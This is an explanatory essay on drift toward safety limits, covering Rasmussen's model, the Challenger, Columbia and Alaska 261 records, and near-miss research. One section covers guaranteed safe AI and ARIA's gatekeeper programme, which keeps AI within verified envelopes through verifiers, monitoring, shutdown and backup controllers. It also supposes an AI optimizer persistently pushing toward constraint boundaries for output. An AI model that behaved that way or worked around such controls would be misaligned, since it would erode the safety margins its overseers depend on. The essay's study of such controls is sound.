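# Drift toward the boundary of safe operation through locally acceptable changes

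## What drift toward a safety limit is

Drift is the movement of a system toward a safety limit through a series of changes, each of which looks acceptable to the people who make it. For example, the managers of a chemical plant might run its reactor slightly hotter to raise output. A year later, they inspect it less often because the last few inspections found nothing. Both changes pass review and nobody breaks a rule, but together they bring the plant closer to an accident than anyone would have agreed to in one step. The concept comes from safety science, the study of how accidents arise in fields such as nuclear power, shipping and medicine.

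The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reported some experts' concern that power uprates (increases in a reactor's output), life extensions and heavier use of the fuel could challenge a nuclear plant's original safety margins while the plant still met every regulatory requirement (NEA, 2007). The agency also noted that the combined effect of several design changes can exceed the sum of their separate effects.

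Any account of drift has to distinguish the safety boundary from the declared limit. The safety boundary is the real limit, beyond which people lose control of the system or harm occurs, whether or not anyone knows where that limit is. The declared limit is the one people have written down and enforce, such as a maximum temperature in an operating manual. It may be well inside the safety boundary or, if someone has made a mistake, outside it. The operating point is the system's current state, described by the variables that matter for safety.

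### Rasmussen's diagram

The best-known picture of drift comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Rasmussen wanted to describe the forces that shape everyday behaviour rather than explain accidents by listing human errors. He pointed out that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants who want to strike do so by working according to the rules. After an accident, an investigator will therefore easily find someone who broke a rule. Rasmussen's approach resembles thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its boundary conditions and gradients without following each molecule.

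His diagram shows the possible ways of doing a job as a space. Goals and instructions leave many choices open, and people make these choices based on workload, cost, the risk of failure, and even the joy of exploring. Three boundaries enclose the space. Past the boundary to economic failure, the organisation cannot afford the way it works. Past the boundary to unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up. The third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, is the safety boundary. If crossing it is irreversible, an error or an accident may follow.

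Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure. Workers try to minimize effort, which moves it away from overload. Together, these pressures push work toward the safety boundary, although neither group is aiming for it. Rasmussen thought that a systematic migration toward the boundary was very likely.

The movement is irregular because local conditions keep changing and people vary their methods to cope. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The variation has no direction of its own, but it lets people discover which ways of working are cheaper or easier, and they tend to keep those. Rasmussen wrote no equation for this, but a random walk with a slight bias produces the same pattern. Suppose that each change shifts the operating point toward the boundary by 0.1 units on average, with an independent random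 scatter (standard deviation) of 1 unit. After 25 changes the expected shift is 2.5 units and the scatter is 5, so the record would show mostly noise. After 400 changes the expected shift is 40 units and the scatter is only 20. The expected shift grows in proportion to the number of changes and the scatter only with its square root, so a drift that noise hides over a month may dominate over several years.

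Rasmussen drew safety campaigns as a "counter gradient" that helps maintain the distance from the boundary, but he was not optimistic about them. The pressures from cost and effort never stop, so a campaign works only as long as it pushes back continuously, and the struggle for a good safety culture never ends.

Rasmussen's diagram also includes a line for the perceived boundary of acceptable performance. People cannot see the real boundary, so they act on their belief about where it is. Rasmussen labelled the gap between the perceived and real boundaries an error margin, which protects people while their belief is on the cautious side. But little in daily work corrects a belief that has become too optimistic, especially in a plant with several layers of defence, where losing one layer has no immediate visible effect. Rasmussen therefore put more hope in making the boundaries visible than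 in urging people to be careful.

In court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, Rasmussen found that organisations had migrated toward an accident under cost pressure, where others had seen a coincidence of independent failures. He mapped the Zeebrugge case, the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Excess cargo and passengers had impaired the ship's stability. In other departments, time pressure and the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge had contributed to a changed docking procedure and unsafe habits among the crew. Each decision maker was trying to save money locally, and none could see the whole situation.

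These are interpretations made after the fact, of cases that ended badly, and the diagram has no units. It has proved hard to turn into something measurable. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, gives two reasons for this in software. First, many of the valuable signals, such as effort or remaining margin, are shares of a whole, so when one share rises, another must fall, and an ordinary anomaly detector can confuse a safe trade-off with an accumulation of risk. Second, the parts of a software system change so often that a monitor built around the old parts becomes outdated before the rare events near the boundary occur.

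### The marginal boundary

The physician Richard Cook later worked with Rasmussen to apply the model to hospitals. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) starts from the fact that the exact location of the safety boundary is uncertain and only accidents reveal it unambiguously. Organisations prefer not to learn its location that way, so over time they settle on a "marginal boundary", the point beyond which people inside the organisation consider operations unacceptable. It resembles a declared limit, but social norms, written or not, maintain it. Crossing it knowingly violates those norms. Staff who discover that they have crossed it by accident quickly return to the accepted side and often describe the episode as a near miss.

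Systems tend to run close to the marginal boundary, because staying far from it takes too much money or effort to sustain when no accidents are happening. A painful, well-publicised accident usually shifts this boundary inward in one step, and it creeps outward during long quiet periods. Under pressure, people deliberately take the operating point a little beyond it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". Usually no accident follows, because there was room between the marginal boundary and the safety boundary. After enough of these excursions, people treat the new position as ordinary, and the next excursion starts from there. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the social side of this process normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its standard as normal because no disaster has followed.

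A period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each excursion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident, there is about a 60 percent chance that fifty in a row will cause none.

Cook and Rasmussen describe an example of such an accepted practice. A surgical team anaesthetised a patient who would need an intensive-care bed after the operation. No bed was free, but another patient was due to leave one, and it had become routine in that hospital to begin surgery on the expectation that a bed would open up, which had presumably worked many times. The other patient's condition then deteriorated, the bed did not become free, and the team had to cancel the operation with the first patient already under anaesthetic.

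The distance to the boundary is only part of the risk, because some systems can also move a long way at once. "Going solid" is nuclear slang for a boiler that has filled completely with liquid water, which abruptly changes its behaviour and makes it hard to control. A hospital goes solid when every unit is full. A patient waiting for a relative to drive him home can then hold up an operating theatre several departments away. Cook and Rasmussen thought this most dangerous after a long accident-free period, when the marginal boundary has crept outward and a sudden large movement starts closer to the safety limit. They also noted that most safety work tried to weaken the pressures or shift the boundaries, and that little or none tried to find out where the operating point actually was.

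### Margin, and the two ways to lose it

Safety margin is "a fuzzy term", according to a nuclear-safety text from the OECD. People generally agree that a margin is a distance between two values, but it is often unclear which two. In one usage in the text, the margin is the distance from the regulator's acceptance criterion (the declared limit) to the value at which a barrier stops working (the safety boundary), which leaves out the operating point.

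For the study of drift, the useful quantity is the distance between the operating point and a limit, provided one states which limit. Where the limit is a maximum, write *L* for the limit, *x* for the operating point and *M* for the margin:

*M* = *L* − *x*

The change in the margin is then the movement of the limit minus the movement of the operating point:

Δ*M* = Δ*L* − Δ*x*

Take a vessel with a limit of 100 degrees that runs at 80, so that the margin is 20. If the operators let the temperature rise to 85, the limit has not moved, and the margin changes by 0 − 5 = −5. Now go back to 80 degrees and suppose that engineers find corrosion in the vessel and cut the limit from 100 to 95. The temperature has not moved, and the margin changes by −5 − 0 = −5. Either way 15 degrees remain. If both things happen, 10 remain. (For a quantity that has to stay above a minimum, the signs reverse.)

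A thermometer would detect the rise to 85 but not the corrosion. If nobody had inspected the vessel, the real boundary would have moved closer while the manual still gave 100 and the dial still showed 80. An organisation that monitors only its own operating point can therefore miss a loss of margin that happens without any change in how it operates.

The same terms can describe marginal creep. Suppose the safety boundary is at 110, the declared limit at 100 and the operating point at 80. After some uneventful years, a committee raises the declared limit to 105, and the operators respond by running at 85. The margin to the declared limit is still 20, so a monthly compliance report would show no change, but the margin to the safety boundary has fallen from 30 to 25.

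### What guaranteed safe AI offers

In all of this, people are guessing where the boundary is. One line of AI research aims to calculate it instead. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests can expose dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, because testers may miss it, and that AI in safety-critical roles should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Their framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically the AI system's environment and how the system's outputs affect it. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

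For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's parts and the behaviour of other road users. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to level 10. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count levels 8 to 10 as strong.

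The verified envelope is the set of states and actions for which the verifier has established the safety specification. The name comes from the flight envelope of an aircraft, the range of speeds and altitudes within which it is designed to fly. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts this kind of envelope, which the safety researcher David Woods uses, with Rasmussen's diagram. The diagram has a single boundary that matters for accidents, whereas an envelope has many sides, and crossing any of them can end badly. Rasmussen was also describing people who work under fatigue and limited budgets, so we can't tell from his model whether an AI system that optimizes against a formal constraint would behave the same way.

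Inside the verified envelope, the system's behaviour meets the specification, with certainty or with at least a stated probability, as long as the world model is right. Deadline pressure can't create exceptions to a correct proof, as it can when a colleague has to approve them. But the guarantee fails if the world model stops being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a good record in road tests might cease to predict safety if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A proof that assumed the earlier driving style would have the same weakness. They suggest putting a whole set of possible human behaviours into the world model and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them. The guarantee then survives any change in driving that stays within the set, but the car has to be more cautious. Elsewhere they warn that using powerful AI is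 likely to create novel situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift.

They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is useful for the study of drift, since an explicit assumption can still become false over time, but someone can check it later.

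Many guarantees also cover only a finite period. Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why its length matters. If a proof covers *n* steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and about 37 percent for 1,000. Developers can therefore deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They can also monitor it for signs that the world model is inaccurate and keep a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over, because switching off a controller without a replacement can be dangerous, as in a moving car.

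### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, set out to build systems of this kind. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, David Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed specifications. The plan covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. The machine-learning part was to train controllers with "finite-horizon safety guarantees" and a backup policy for when verification failed. Dalrymple hoped that an organisation would eventually run such a system in production, and that this would help persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only within arrangements that have quantitative guarantees.

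The programme had changed considerably by 2026. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire by default many of the capabilities that the machine-learning team was supposed to develop. ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, reports that the £18 million for this work went to the tools instead. She also judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme toward making society more resilient.

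ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end, according to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. On the programme's funding page, ARIA asks applicants for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Ammann still lists grids, transport and medical devices for later, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

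Running a verified controller on part of a power grid for years, under ordinary commercial pressure, would have been close to a direct test of whether a proof stops drift or whether drift continues in places the proof does not cover. That test is now further off. The pressures in Rasmussen's diagram would remain in such a grid. Its owners would still want more output at lower cost, and an optimizer would search for ways to get it far more persistently than any shift crew.

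## Recognizing drift in the Challenger and Columbia records

The best-documented cases of drift come from the American space shuttle. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and *Columbia* broke up during its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, each with the loss of seven lives. Before every launch, NASA's managers and contractors had to certify that the shuttle was ready and deal with known problems, so investigators could later follow their reasoning from one flight to the next.

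### The O-rings

Two solid rocket boosters, each stacked from steel segments, helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Two thin rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments against the hot gas inside, and a layer of putty kept the heat off both. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the declared limit for erosion was in effect zero.

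The first warning came in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, when engineers pressurised a booster case with water and found that the joint opened under load. Thiokol had calculated that it would close, but did not expect significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design alone. He also wrote two memos of protest, which a branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to them. By the end of 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the second O-ring to work in all but the worst-fitting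 joints.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, eroding it by 0.053 inches. No primary O-ring in a field joint on a recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion. Yet nobody raised the damage at the readiness reviews for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol gave a reason for accepting it. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly three times the pressure in a firing booster. The margin was 0.005 inches, and Marshall recorded that the problem was no constraint on future launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall,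 told the Rogers Commission that tests had shown a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, more than twice the worst erosion found in a field joint, 0.053 inches. His comparison raised the margin to 0.072 inches, though nobody had improved the joint, because it used a higher limit and replaced the worst predicted erosion with the worst observed.

Meanwhile, one of the precautions was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 psi. The stronger blast made holes in the putty, and in flight these holes focused hot gas on the ring. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase and to 88 percent at 200 psi. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection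 but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the leak test worked.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after an exceptional cold spell, with its O-rings at 53°F. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints ("blow-by") and for the first time heated a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It still judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". The shuttle projects office received an 18-page briefing, which was cut to one page for the headquarters review. That page left out temperature and gave redundancy as a reason to fly, although NASA had formally stopped relying on the secondary ring two years earlier.

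That April, a flight contradicted the erosion estimate. A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the estimated maximum of 0.090, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring held, but the gas had eroded it too. In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the estimated maximum applied only to a ring that seals, and that this one had been faulty from the start. The 100 psi leak test had missed the fault, but he expected a 200 psi test to catch the next one.

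That explanation may have been right about the one ring. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failed prediction at the nozzle had not made him doubt the similar prediction for the field joints, on which he had placed no constraint. The failure of a field joint destroyed *Challenger*. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so because he was asked to. Marshall's staff then marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, and the constraint did not come up in *Challenger*'s readiness review.

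### Feynman's objection to the safety factor

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, attacked the reasoning behind these margins in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He recounts that officials had observed erosion a third of the way through a ring's radius, and that because a ring failed only when cut through the whole radius, they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge that engineers design to carry three times its expected load, so that it can cope with surprises. He argued that if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor.

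The rings were not supposed to erode. Nobody understood why they eroded badly on some flights and not on others, so nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight. Feynman also criticised the mathematical model used to predict erosion. It was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice the fitted value. If the estimate of 0.090 inches was too low by the same factor, the real maximum would have been 0.180 inches, well beyond the 0.125 inches that had passed the test.

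Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines, which had not caused an accident. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half the time that two test engines had each run without failure. After cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, exactly the time at which engineers had found the earliest cracks. Officials then treated the cracks as a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem, arguing that a cracked blade was not a failure because inspectors could replace it before it broke. Feynman conceded that the argument might be correct, but doubted that anyone knew cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them.

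### What the temperature data showed

On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which any had flown. *Challenger* launched with its O-rings at about 31°F.

The flight history supported the engineers more strongly than they knew. Of the 24 previous flights, all four with O-ring temperatures below 65°F had heat damage in a field joint, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. There are 10,626 ways to pick four flights out of 24, and 35 of them include only damaged flights. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance of this pattern would therefore be about 0.3 percent.

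That figure depends on some choices. One of the warm flights should not count, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure in the field joints to 200 psi, so the higher pressure might explain some of the damage. The Rogers Commission's table of flights makes it possible to repeat the calculation in other ways:

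| Flights and joints counted | Damaged, below 65°F | Damaged, warmer | Chance if temperature is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 flights, field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Without the lost boosters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4% |
| Only flights with the 200 psi field-joint test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1.1% |
| Without the lost boosters, field or nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 11% |

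The pattern remains after correcting for test pressure, but it mostly disappears if the nozzle joints are included, since their rings eroded in warm weather too. There was good reason to look at the field joints separately, because Thiokol had already told NASA in August 1985 that they posed the greatest potential risk. But choosing 65°F as the dividing line after seeing the data makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

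On the night before Challenger's launch, the managers looked only at flights with damage. For the field joints, those flights had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which suggests no clear link between temperature and damage. Nobody presented a comparison with the undamaged flights, which had all launched at 66°F or above. It would have shown that every flight launched below 66°F had field-joint damage.

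The statistician Edward Tufte blamed the engineers for not drawing a simple graph of damage against temperature. Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* argues in their defense that they had ring temperatures for only two flights. NASA did not routinely collect ring temperatures, and air temperature was a poor substitute. By the time the cold flight of January 1985 took off, the air had warmed to the mid-sixties, but the rings were still at 53°F. A graph of air temperatures would have placed this flight, the most important one, among the warm ones.

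The two flights under discussion, at 53 and 75°F, had both suffered blow-by, as someone on the conference call pointed out. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker and covered more of the joint. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, he could not quantify his concern when asked. Thiokol had a bench test in which a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. But three test motors had fired on the ground at 40 to 49°F without damage. Those firings were a poor guide to flight because workers had smoothed the putty in the motors by hand.

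The engineers also had to prove that the launch would fail. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by their recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April. During a break in the call, a Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then changed his recommendation. He later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that he had not noticed the roles reversing that night.

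The Rogers Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the effect of temperature. The Online Ethics Center gives a good reason why a few engineers could not have done that analysis in an afternoon, but this does not excuse NASA and Thiokol for failing to do it in the year after the cold flight.

### Foam

The shuttle's external tank held very cold fuel, so NASA covered it with insulating foam to keep ice from forming. The written requirements allowed no debris to come off the tank's critical zone, because the orbiter's heat-protection tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. NASA never met this requirement. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that workers had to replace more than 300.

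The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA's response to foam loss changed while the requirement stayed the same. The worst losses came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where the tank joined the orbiter. When a large piece came off in 1983, NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly, which under its rules had to be solved or shown to be harmless before the next flight. Managers closed the anomaly after workers had repaired the tiles, and the closing documents did not address why the foam had come off.

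In 1990 officials began to describe foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992 they launched a mission before closing the previous mission's foam anomaly. Later that year a piece of the ramp caused the largest area of tile damage yet. One NASA office closed the resulting anomaly as an "accepted risk" and another as "not a safety-of-flight issue". These labels were incompatible under NASA's definitions, because the first meant a real threat that managers had decided to tolerate and the second meant no threat. After especially heavy foam losses in 1997, engineers tried fixes over nine flights, and managers closed the anomaly when shedding had fallen to an acceptable level, which the Board noted was about the level of earlier flights.

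In 1988 debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off *Atlantis*. The mission's commander believed that re-entry heat might have burned through the hull if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie under that spot.

On October 7, 2002, a piece of the ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off and hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done with every earlier ramp loss it had noticed. The shuttle's managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. The report was due on December 5, after the next launch, which was scheduled for November 10. The deadline then slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight.

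At the readiness review on October 31, the tank's manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed and that the probability of losing foam was no higher than before. But the design had changed, and the last point meant only that another loss was as likely as before. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp area would shed no foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the rate of ramp losses at about one flight in ten, based on seven losses in 72 flights with usable images. The probability of at least one loss in the next two flights is about 2 percent using the safety office's figure and 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, using the Board's.

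The reviewers agreed to call foam loss an accepted risk. Because the October loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require *Columbia*'s readiness review to discuss it, and the review documents omitted it. On January 16, 2003, foam from the same ramp struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Managers treated the strike as a maintenance matter and declined to have the damage inspected in orbit. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry.

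### Rule-following or overriding a known danger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that the O-ring decisions repeated a sequence in which nobody had to believe they were doing anything dangerous. A signal of danger appeared, engineers analysed it, and officials accepted the risk for stated reasons. The accepted damage then became the norm for judging the next signal.

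Vaughan thought two features of the organisation kept the drift going. One was production pressure, which included both direct demands to hurry and a shared understanding that a competent engineer works within a budget and a schedule. The other was structural secrecy, her term for how specialisation, long reporting chains and summaries prevent people from seeing the whole problem, even when nobody is hiding anything. The one-page O-ring summary that reached headquarters is an example.

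Vaughan first looked for misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explaining that misconduct, by her definition, required rule violations, and that she began with those in the Rogers Commission's report. She came to think that the people involved had largely followed the rules. A waiver, for example, was a formal procedure under NASA's rules, though it looks like an evasion to an outsider.

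A rival interpretation is that managers knew about the danger and went ahead under pressure. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission held that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The written warnings were blunt. In July 1985 Boisjoly told Thiokol's management that a failed field joint could lead to loss of life, and in October a colleague opened a report on the stalled repair work with the word "HELP!"

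For *Columbia*, the schedule pressure is easy to document. NASA wanted to launch a section of the space station by February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but their staff disagreed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with the staff. The Board also used Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to describe the history of decisions about foam.

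Vaughan's account seems the better one for the years before *Challenger*'s last flight. Documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the field joint as having a backup long after its reclassification. These documents predate the accident, so they are better evidence of what managers believed than later testimony. The engineers who opposed the launch had adapted too. They proposed a minimum of 53°F, the temperature of the flight with the worst field-joint blow-by so far, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying within the existing range of experience.

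The rival account is more convincing for the night of January 27, when managers heard the objection and reversed the recommendation. At least one reporting rule had also failed by then, since launch constraints were supposed to reach the programme manager's level and the O-ring constraint never did.

### Signs to look for in another record

If managers have overridden a known danger, a reviewer may find the objections in memos and minutes. If the danger has come to seem normal, there may be no objections to find. The reviewer then has to put the original requirement next to the reasons for each exception, in date order, and look for signs such as these:

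- People compare a new event with earlier events and no longer with the requirement. NASA's category "in-family" allowed this explicitly, since managers could apply it to out-of-limits performance that had happened before.
- The tolerable amount of damage rises although the equipment is the same. A good test can justify this, so the reviewer should check whether it reproduced real operating conditions.
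- Someone closes a problem after repairing the damage or changing its category, and the cause remains.
- The same exception recurs, and nobody has said what would end it.
- An investigation is due after the next time the system will face the hazard.
- A justification relies on a backup that the organisation has already declared unreliable.
- The analysis includes only the occasions when something went wrong.
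- A doubt in the engineers' report is missing from the version that senior managers received.

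## Testing whether a history of small changes was drift

A reviewer who finds these signs in a record has shown that standards loosened. Showing that the loosening caused the accident takes more evidence, because organisations without accidents may have loosened their standards just as much.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker built his account of "drift into failure" around Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000. A nut that travels along a long screw, the jackscrew, sets the angle of the MD-80's horizontal tail. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wears away. On Flight 261 the thread failed, and the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch.

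The manufacturer had originally advised airlines to grease the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours, and soon added a check of the wear on the thread every 3,600 hours. Dekker traces how both intervals grew at Alaska Airlines:

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
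| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

According to Dekker, each extension made sense locally and was only an increment away from the previous norm. Nobody broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. But some of the increments were large. The 1985 change doubled the interval between wear checks from 2,500 to 5,000 hours, which took it from well inside the manufacturer's recommendation to well outside it. The 1996 change lengthened the lubrication interval by 59 percent.

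It is also unclear how much the long intervals contributed. The recovered jackscrew showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled lubrication, so a mechanic may have missed the job or done it badly. One missed lubrication leaves the part without fresh grease for about 700 hours on a 350-hour schedule, but about 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour one. Drift may have made an ordinary maintenance error fatal, which is a weaker claim than saying that drift caused the crash.

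### The hindsight objection

Researchers choose cases like this one because they ended in disaster, then work backwards through thousands of decisions and pick out the ones that point toward the accident. Researchers seldom study organisations that made similar changes and had no accident, so nobody knows how unusual the changes were.

Studying only accidents cannot show whether drift made them more likely. Suppose that 1,000 organisations have ten accidents between them, and a study of those accidents finds that nine were in organisations that had relaxed their standards. If 900 of the 1,000 had relaxed their standards, the accident rate is 1 percent in both groups, and relaxing them made no difference. If only 300 had, the rate among them is 3 percent, about 21 times as high as the 0.14 percent among the rest.

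The analyst also chooses where the history starts. Long (2025), in *Fallibility Realised is NOT 'Drift into Failure'*, a blog post on a study of the Pike River mine disaster in New Zealand, asks why an analysis should go back three years rather than to the beginning of the world. He thinks the word "drift" depends on hindsight, because people call uneventful work a success until something goes wrong and then call the same work drift. Long is polemical, but nobody can test a theory of drift unless it identifies drift before the accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen similarly argue that a major accident can seem to prove a safety theory wrong until someone explains in hindsight how the accident fits the theory.

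Dekker treats hindsight mainly as a problem of understanding people. In *Drifting into failure* (2013), he argues that normal work by normal people hides a drift toward failure that is easy to see in retrospect. His remedy is to reconstruct what decision makers knew and the pressures they faced, so that their choices make sense as they did at the time. He also names five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to initial conditions, unruly technology, and protective structures (such as committees and regulators) that contribute to the failure.

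This is a good answer to investigators who blame people for missing what became obvious only after the outcome, but it does not supply the missing comparison. If drift consists of normal work, it should be common in organisations that never have an accident, and Dekker writes that all open systems are "continually adrift" inside their safety envelopes. Drift alone therefore cannot explain why one airline lost an aircraft and another did not. The theory would also have to include how far or how fast an organisation must drift before its risk rises noticeably, which the five features don't cover.

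### Near-miss experiments

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide who learns of a near miss and can compare them with a control group. In an experiment from *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants planned the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could suffer damage, and the students among them received payoffs. Both groups saw data on failures, but only the near-miss group read a final paragraph telling them of a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley found that people tended to count near misses as successes and took more risk after learning of one.

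In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), the same researchers and a colleague found the pattern in other settings. People with different levels of expertise showed it in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. They took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that in the team's hurricane and flood studies, both risk professionals and members of the public protected themselves less after a near miss.

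Work from outside this team includes Kirshner's (2021) *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, which reports four studies based on the idea that near misses lead to risky decisions through base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such cases end badly. Evidence from real evacuations is mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996, and Hurricane Fran, which followed it. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, in which the false alarm over Bertha would have made people less willing to evacuate for Fran.

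The experiments make it credible that people can become bolder after a lucky escape, which is one step of drift. But the participants were individuals making a few decisions, while organisations drift over years, through decisions made by committees that include people whose job is to object. A study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 is closer to that setting. According to ScienceBlog, its researchers found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Whether an organisation drifts after a near miss or learns from it therefore seems to depend on management.

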